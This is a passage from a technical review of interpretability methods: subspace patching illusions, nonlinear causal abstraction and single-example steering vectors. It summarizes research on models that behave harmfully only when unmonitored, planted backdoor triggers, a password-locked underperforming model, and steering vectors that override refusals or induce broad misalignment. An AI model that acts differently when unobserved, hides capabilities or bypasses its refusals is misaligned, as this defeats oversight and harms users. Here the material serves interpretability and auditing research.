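| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Fitted direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Fitted direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole feed-forward activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, yet patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. The feed-forward layer's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on the output. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed its component in those dimensions. The residual-stream direction lost little of its effect when they removed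 the component that the three most important later heads don't read.

A held-out test doesn't catch this problem, because the misleading direction also generalized to test sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. When the researchers replaced the feed-forward step's weights with random numbers, they found an even stronger misleading direction, so it didn't depend on anything the step had learned in training. They expect similar directions in most feed-forward steps between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream.

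This may also explain why ROME can change a fact at layers where causal tracing doesn't locate it. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits with a subspace intervention. The intervention had almost no effect when they removed its disconnected part. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway through a layer that doesn't store the fact.

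### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a model's inputs determine the directions in which its activations vary, and nothing keeps this variation out of the disconnected dimensions. A direction that faithfully represents a variable will therefore usually have a disconnected part, and it isn't spurious just because removing that part weakens its effect.

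They apply the removal test to the third neuron, which everyone agrees produces the effect. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the full effect.

This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length one would increase the loss, but with that rescaling the patching formula gives an output of 5, the full effect. The combined direction also recovers the full effect after rescaling, because its remainder points the same way. The removal test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, where only one direction affects the output. In GPT-2's feed-forward step, 768 dimensions affect the output, so the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is more informative.

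Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 direction is too weak to matter. They read an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything and point out that the logit difference can halve without changing any answer. For example, the probability of the right name might fall only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply in their paper that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes about half of the difference is important.

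Their experiment on facts has a clearer flaw, which Wu and colleagues identify. The experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction only had to make the model return the source's answer. This is per-example optimization again, and success provides little evidence about how the model recalls facts.

If better experiments confirmed the effect, Wu and colleagues would regard it as "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That is a reasonable claim about what the network can do when someone changes its state, but it doesn't show that the network uses the same route on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) draws a similar distinction. It treats unnatural activations as harmless if they differ from natural ones only in ways that later layers ignore, and as pernicious if they trigger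 hidden pathways.

The −8% result for the whole feed-forward activation is good evidence that GPT-2 doesn't rely on this step for the position signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the step could instead contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects cancel. They consider this unlikely, partly because misleading directions appear even with random weights.

### Nonlinear maps can match any algorithm

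DAS is a special case of causal abstraction, a more general method for testing whether a network implements an algorithm. The method uses an invertible map φ from the network's activations to new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. To patch a variable, the researcher applies φ to the source and base activations, copies the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, and applies the inverse of φ to the result. In standard DAS, φ is a rotation.

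Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when φ can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
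- The network has enough layers and neurons to represent the algorithm's variables in the order the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

None of these concerns how the network solves the task. Because each activation identifies its input, φ can act like a lookup table. For every combination of base and source, it can arrange the coordinates so that the patched activation produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, and their proof doesn't show that a map found on some inputs will work on others.

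One test of trained maps between networks and algorithms used a small network that receives four inputs, each a list of four numbers, and judges whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are equal. The proposed algorithm first checks the two pairs separately. With a flexible nonlinear map, this algorithm matched the network nearly perfectly in every layer. With rotations, the match was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, so a researcher who used only rotations might conclude that the results of these checks are no longer present there.

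The most flexible maps also reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing on a yes-or-no question. On a version of the task with Mary and John, nonlinear maps matched a simple algorithm almost perfectly to randomly initialized Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest models can't do this task even after training.

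These networks don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover. A map trained on the algorithm's answers can supply a skill the network lacks, much as a soft prompt can supply a fact.

The problem did show up in one held-out test, where the nonlinear map's accuracy was low on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Rotations were more reliable from the start, since they came close to a perfect match on the name task only after the 410M model was fully trained. But even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task.

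### Linear maps can join unrelated features

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out lookup tables but not spurious matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are", which no competent model of English should follow. The map was a rotation followed by an invertible linear transformation of only two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, the fitted map let the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences.

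The map connects a direction that separates men from women to one that changes the verb. Neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant, and the model may use both for other purposes. The researchers prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the first direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and the second reliably controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, but rotations worked less well in their experiments.

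The same thing can happen with a hypothesis that, unlike the gender rule, is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B might add two-digit numbers by storing whether the ones digits produce a carry. If so, copying the stored value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, to 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did.

The researchers then deleted the two dimensions the map had found. The model's addition accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random pairs of dimensions. The model therefore hardly needs these dimensions for addition, although other parts of it may have compensated for their loss. The same kind of map could also use the carry to shift answers by amounts other than 10. This works like a random-target control, since no carrying rule would produce those answers.

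*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) plants hidden pathways in models and measures what share of DAS's successes depend on them. For subject-verb agreement, the share was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2, 17% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. When a hidden pathway is easier to use than the natural mechanism, the search takes it, and high accuracy is then no evidence about the natural mechanism.

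### When a part has more effect than the whole

In Makelov and colleagues' GPT-2 results, the fitted direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, while copying the entire residual stream reduced it by 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that fitted directions often have a larger effect than copying the full stream, largely because of how the directions were trained.

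Their baseline is whole-state patching, which copies the complete activation at the same place. It involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w measure how strongly the output responds to each number in the activation. For small changes,

effect of patching along v ≈ (Δ · v)(v · w)

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to Δ · w, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

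The three-neuron network is linear, so the formula is exact there. Copying all three neurons changes the output from 1 to 5, an effect of 4. The direction with the largest effect is roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Patching along it changes the output from 1 to 9.3, an effect of 8.3, and also patching the remaining directions would reduce the effect by 4.3. A search that rewards larger effects would choose this direction over the third neuron, even though 9.3 is much further from the source's output of 5.

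If the output always responds along the same direction, the largest possible effect relative to the whole is

½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

where θ is the angle between w and the average Δ. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle in the last activation before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. Its median was 79.7 degrees, at which a single direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole.

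They trained DAS on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion weights. At this last activation, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the probability of the source's answer rises, DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times that of whole-state patching, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, to a squared error with the effect of replacing the input as its target, the median effect was within 3% of that target.

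The excess persisted on held-out prompts from RAVEL, a benchmark of factual attributes. DAS exceeded the whole in 223 of the 224 cases where a single direction clearly could do so.

The researchers compared the two kinds of patching earlier in the network, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B has to judge a movie from the sentence "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". At the word "cherished" in layer 10, patching the whole state moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the input did, while patching the DAS direction moved it 86% as far.

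At 4,300 places, DAS showed a significant positive effect, usually a small one, where whole-state patching did not. Holding all attention weights at their values from the base run removed 58% of DAS's total excess effect over whole-state patching. A learned direction can make later positions attend more to the patched position, even when copying the whole activation would leave their attention unchanged.

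The CausalGym benchmark ranks methods by the size of their effects on 29 linguistic tasks. DAS has the highest published scores, typically two to three times those of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to the training objective and find no sign that DAS locates the variables better.

They recommend reporting every learned effect beside the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, either alone or together with one other region, whichever effect is larger. If the learned effect exceeds that whole-state effect, researchers shouldn't count the excess as stronger evidence about that place. If whole-state patching has no effect there, a learned effect shouldn't count as evidence that the network uses the place at all. The check also repeats the learned patch with attention held fixed, and it takes at most five forward passes per test pair.

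The size of an effect can't show whether a direction is the right one. In the three-neuron network, the combined direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it passes the check. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole state, although several other tests support it. Training DAS to match whole-state patching brought its effects close to that baseline throughout the network, but this agreement isn't independent confirmation because the baseline was the training target.

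### Limits on the map and their costs

Restricting the map to rotations makes accidental matches less likely, but the search may miss variables that a model stores in a more complicated form. It's unclear how often this happens. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Sutter and colleagues, who studied nonlinear maps, found no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow, and they advise deciding case by case.

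Testing on new names or facts requires little more than a varied dataset. It exposes maps that have memorized their training examples, but the GPT-2 direction shows that it doesn't reveal dormant routes. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream instead of the inside of a feed-forward step, because everything a model has computed at a position passes through the residual stream. The researcher then learns less about which component is responsible for the behavior, and the map for the carry in Llama was misleading even in the residual stream.

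Deleting the subspace tests whether the model needs it. This test would have cast doubt on the carry, but it can also lead researchers to reject a real mechanism if the model has a backup.

The most direct safeguard is to run the same search on an algorithm that the model almost certainly doesn't follow, such as the gender rule for verbs. If the map matches that algorithm about as well as it matches the serious hypothesis, the second match is hardly any evidence that the model follows the hypothesis. The control requires a second training run and a false algorithm of similar difficulty. It may also rule out every map flexible enough to find a nonlinear variable, so researchers couldn't test for one this way.

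## Steering vectors trained on one prompt and tested on others

DAS learns a direction from many pairs of inputs, and researchers then test it on new ones. They can test a steering vector fitted to a single prompt in a similar way by adding it, unchanged, to the model's activations on other prompts. Subramani and colleagues fitted each of their sentence vectors to reproduce one text, so most of their tests didn't apply a vector to other prompts.

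### Promoting or suppressing one completion

Building a steering vector from average activations takes many examples of both the wanted and the unwanted behavior. An auditor who suspects that a model misbehaves in rare situations may have no examples of the misbehavior at all. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, fitted vectors to single examples instead. They froze the model, chose one prompt x and one completion y, and ran a gradient search for a vector v to add to the activations. They used three kinds of loss:

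- Promotion steering makes the completion more likely, by lowering −log p(y | x, v).
- Suppression steering makes the completion less likely, by lowering −log(1 − p(y | x, v)).
- Mixed steering promotes one completion and suppresses another.

Promotion gives the search a target output, as in most of the searches in earlier sections. Suppression gives it less information, because penalizing one refusal doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

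### Which behaviors carried over

One set of experiments used Poser, a collection of 24 models that choose between two actions, A and B, in fictional scenarios. Half of the models always choose the benign action. The other half choose the harmful one if the scenario implies nobody is monitoring them. Poser's creators had tried to find a vector that controls this choice, using only prompts on which the models behave well. Adding their vector led to harmful choices, but so did subtracting it.

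Dunefsky and Cohan took one of the deceptive models and fitted each vector to a single scenario in which it behaved well. These are the shares of test scenarios in which their best vector changed the model's choice:

| Scenario | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored, benign choice by default | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| Unmonitored, harmful choice by default | 15.9% | 83.4% |

The table rules out two simple explanations. A vector that made the model favor one letter would change only about half of the monitored choices, assuming the harmful action is A as often as B. A vector that reversed every answer would also change the unmonitored choices when added. Dunefsky found such a vector at a later layer. Since the search used no scenario in which the model misbehaved, the result is good evidence that the vector acts on something the model had learned. How well a vector worked depended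 on its training example, although the median larger vector also did well.

Results for refusals varied more. On the chat model Gemma-2-2B-it, Dunefsky and Cohan fitted 24 vectors to make the model comply with a harmful request, then tested them on other harmful requests. The best vector succeeded on 96.9% of them, but only three of the 24 exceeded 70%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they fitted one vector, adjusted it using a handful of validation requests, and reached a success rate of 93.1%. They had optimized this vector only to make a short, agreeable opening more likely. Starting the model's replies with almost the same opening, without a vector, succeeded on 30.0%, so the vector did more than insert those words.

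In another case, the steering effect only partly carried over to other prompts. If a researcher begins Gemma's reply with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and then give the facts. Vectors fitted to a single example removed such phrases from every reply, but the model still went back to the facts without signaling the correction.

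Dunefsky at first suspected that the search had failed. He then measured how unlikely various replies were under the base model, the version without chat training. Replies that kept up the false story were by far the least likely, while replies that switched abruptly to the truth were much closer in likelihood to ordinary factual ones. He concluded that the base model can already recover from a false start. The vectors had suppressed the phrase that announces a correction, but the model could still make the correction.

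### From one program to unrelated questions

The new prompts in these tests resembled the training prompt. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, a follow-up by Dunefsky, tests steering vectors on prompts unlike the training prompt. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of some models to give harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful example, such as insecure code.

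Dunefsky trained four steering vectors on Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each to promote a different piece of harmful code in response to a harmless request for a web server. The vectors alone often made the model refuse to answer, so he paired each with a vector that reduces refusals. He then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Harmful answers were much more common than with no vector or with only the refusal-reducing vector, though many answers were still harmless. When he asked what the model would do as ruler of the world, the string "suppress" appeared in 3, 18, 19 and 10 of 100 answers with the four vectors, and in none with either control.

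In the discussion of this result, a reader suggested that a steering vector has no way to memorize its training example and so has to find something general. Dunefsky largely agreed, but the experiments on capacity contradict this explanation. Single vectors of similar size have held hundreds of arbitrary tokens. His other suggestion, that the loss prevented memorization, is more plausible. The loss didn't push the probability of the harmful code as high as possible. It aimed for

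log p(code | harmless request, v) = 0.75 × log p(code | request for harmful code)

For one piece of code, the probability on the right was about 10⁻¹⁰, so the search's target was only about 10⁻⁷·⁵, or three in 100 million. Reaching that target takes much less information about the exact code than making the model write it would. Some information about the example still got into the vector, since the answers about ruling the world shifted from general themes of control to code and hacking as Dunefsky increased the vector's strength.

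*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers a possible reason for the broad effect. It finds that in fine-tuning, the general solution is more stable and efficient than one confined to the narrow task. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found broad effects, mostly above a threshold steering strength, in several model families using vectors built by a different method.

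### Many directions for one behavior

If a behavior depended on one direction, searches from different examples should find similar vectors. Dunefsky compared his four code vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The values ranged from 0.217 to 0.374, with a median of 0.272. Two random vectors of 5,120 numbers would typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so the four vectors are more similar than chance would predict. If each were the sum of one shared direction and an unrelated part of its own, a cosine of 0.272 would mean that the shared part has about 52% of the vector's length, since 0.52² ≈ 0.27.

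Even training for the same behavior on the same data can produce different vectors. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports low cosine similarities between vectors trained for one mathematical function from several random starts. In the refusal experiments, however, Dunefsky and Cohan could move along the straight line between vectors from different examples without raising the loss. Kuratov and colleagues found that points between two vectors that reproduce the same text gave errors. Solutions may form a wide connected region when many outputs satisfy the behavior, but be scattered when the output must match an exact text.

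A shared direction can't account for every case. *Deep causal transcoding* cites a search that found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that make a small Qwen model write code. The squared cosines between perpendicular vectors and any direction sum to at most 1, so with 800 vectors the typical cosine is at most about 0.035. Finding a vector that produces a behavior therefore doesn't identify the direction the model ordinarily uses for it, much as Wang and Veitch's successful edits didn't identify particular attention heads.

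### A search with no target

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, removed the target from the search. Their method, known as MELBO, adds a vector θ at an early layer and looks for the one that changes the activations at a later layer the most. For a single prompt, a simple version of the problem is

maximize Σ_t ‖Z_t(θ) − Z_t(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R

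Here Z_t(θ) is the later activation at token position t with the vector in place, and Z_t(0) is the same activation without it. The length R is fixed because the search could otherwise keep increasing the effect by making the vector longer. Mack and Turner usually found a range of R in which the text was fluent but different. Below that range nothing interesting happens, and above it the model may write gibberish. Random vectors of the same length mostly just reworded the model's usual reply, so the search had found unusually influential directions.

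The loss contains no answer, so the search can't copy one into the vector. A researcher can still add some information by choosing which vectors to report. Choosing one of 32 vectors adds at most log2(32) = 5 bits, and choosing R and the layers may add a few more.

The clearest result comes from arithmetic. Mack and Turner gave the base model Qwen-1.8B a solved example with no working, followed by "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" They trained 32 vectors on this prompt, and seven of them made the model write out its steps. With one of these vectors, the model first gave the wrong answer, 80, then worked through 11 × 9 and reached 99. The same vector raised accuracy on questions with other numbers from 11% to 63%. Selecting one of the 32 vectors adds only a few bits of information, too few to supply the answers to all those questions. The model could already do the calculation, and the vector made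 it work step by step, which asking it to show its working might also have done.

Mack and Turner also tested the method on behaviors they had planted. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve arithmetic problems normally, except that "a=0+0" triggered a declaration of love for cheese and "a=0+1" triggered repeated statements of hatred. They then trained 100 vectors on one ordinary problem. In both versions, at least one vector brought out each planted behavior, although neither the prompt nor the loss mentioned it. The search failed to find a subtler planted behavior, in which the model swaps addition and multiplication in its working.

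Of 32 vectors trained on one harmful request in a larger chat model, most only reworded the refusal, but two overrode it and two made the model treat the question as part of a fantasy game. One of the fantasy-game vectors made the model answer questions about taming cats and mining diamonds as if they were about Minecraft. The game context carried over to these new questions, but some answers became less accurate. The steered model said that players tame wolves with fish, which is wrong, while the unsteered model answered correctly when asked about Minecraft. Subtracting a vector that overrode refusals also had a consistent effect, making the model refuse harmless requests such as how to tie shoes.

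A variant of the method trains a small weight adapter instead of a vector, which gives the optimization more freedom. One such adapter made the small model reason in Portuguese on every version of the arithmetic task, but the model's mistakes varied with the numbers in the problem. Mack and Turner had the impression that adapters generalized less coherently to other prompts than vectors did.

*Deep causal transcoding* tests a later version of the method on a math model that other researchers had trained to perform badly without a password. The search used eight questions without their answers and produced 512 vectors. The vector that scored best on 32 validation questions raised accuracy on 100 test questions from 3% to 23%, while the password raised it to 65%. Choosing one of 512 vectors adds at most 9 bits of information, so the recovered skill must have come almost entirely from the model.

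### Activations outside the normal range

In the discussion of Mack and Turner's work, one reader objected that these vectors may push activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. In that case, the vectors would show what someone can make the network do, but not necessarily how it works now. The reader compared the network to a computer program, whose output can be explained without the code that would run only if someone altered the program's memory.

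The concern is realistic because the search favors large changes and has no constraint that keeps the activations ordinary. Mishra and colleagues proved that steering almost surely produces states no prompt can reach. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* uses a simple example to show that even copying ordinary values from one run to another can produce an abnormal combination. Suppose ordinary activations fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from its center.

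One reply proposed keeping the steered activations close to normal. A researcher could fit a Gaussian distribution to ordinary activations, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and limit the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

which measures how unusual an activation a is, given how ordinary ones vary. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses this distance to check activation patches and by default flags those with D above 2. That threshold needs care in high dimensions. For a vector of 2,048 numbers drawn from the Gaussian itself, D averages about 45, so without rescaling, a limit of 2 would flag practically everything. Comparing a steered activation with the distances of ordinary ones would avoid this. Another approach, which *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* attributes to Luo and colleagues, trains a diffusion model on activations and uses it to move steered ones back toward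 the normal range.

Another reader doubted that anyone could draw the boundary reliably, arguing that a small dataset may represent the later layers poorly and that real users write strange prompts, including deliberate attacks. The reader suggested searching for a realistic prompt with the same effect as the vector. The original objector replied that a prompt search is itself quite flexible, so passing that test would mean little, but accepted that steering vectors can be useful outside the normal range.

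Another reply argued that the behaviors themselves were probably natural. It conceded that a search for a chosen fact can succeed even on a network with random weights, but MELBO doesn't aim at any particular behavior, and it still found the planted ones. This is a good answer for claims about what the weights contain, but it doesn't settle how the model computes an ordinary answer, because a vector could bring out a real skill through abnormal computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* likewise argues that the harm done by abnormal activations depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. The mistake about wolves is also a reason not to treat a steered model's failure as good evidence that the unsteered model lacks the knowledge.

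### Eighteen successes out of twenty

A small calculation shows why transfer can be such strong evidence. Suppose a vector has captured only its own training example, and on each unrelated prompt it has a 10% chance of producing the behavior, independently of the others. The chance of at least 18 successes on 20 prompts is

190 × 0.1¹⁸ × 0.9² + 20 × 0.1¹⁹ × 0.9 + 0.1²⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶

where 190 is the number of ways to choose the two failures. Reporting the best of many vectors hardly changes this. With 512 vectors, the chance that any of them would do so well is still at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

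The result depends almost entirely on the prompts being independent. If some are rewordings of others, they may succeed or fail together:

| Twenty test prompts | Chance of at least 18 successes |
|---|---|
| All independent | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Four groups of five that succeed or fail together | 1 in 10,000 |
| One group of twenty that succeed or fail together | 1 in 10 |

Real tests fall in between. The Poser scenarios all ask for a choice between two actions, and the arithmetic questions differ only in their numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows how much a test on similar inputs can miss. On a numerical task, a vector fitted to whole-number inputs did about as well on other whole numbers as a model trained on the task, but it did substantially worse on inputs between the whole numbers. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) also found that the effectiveness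 of writing-style vectors changed greatly when they were applied to summaries and emails. The vector for second-person narration carried over poorly, while the one for tweet style had a stronger effect.

The 10% figure also needs measuring, because some settings are easier to steer than others. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make Gemma-3 12B acknowledge cues in its reasoning. Their effect depended mainly on the test questions. Vectors built from any of the datasets worked on the science benchmark GPQA, including some that had no effect on the dataset they were built from. To estimate the rate for a given test, researchers could fit vectors of the same length to unrelated completions and count how often those vectors produce the behavior.

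Even with unrelated prompts and a measured rate, 18 successes are evidence of a skill only if the correct answer varies between prompts, as it does in the multiplication problems. When the same response counts as success on every prompt, controls are needed to establish whether the model already tended to give it.
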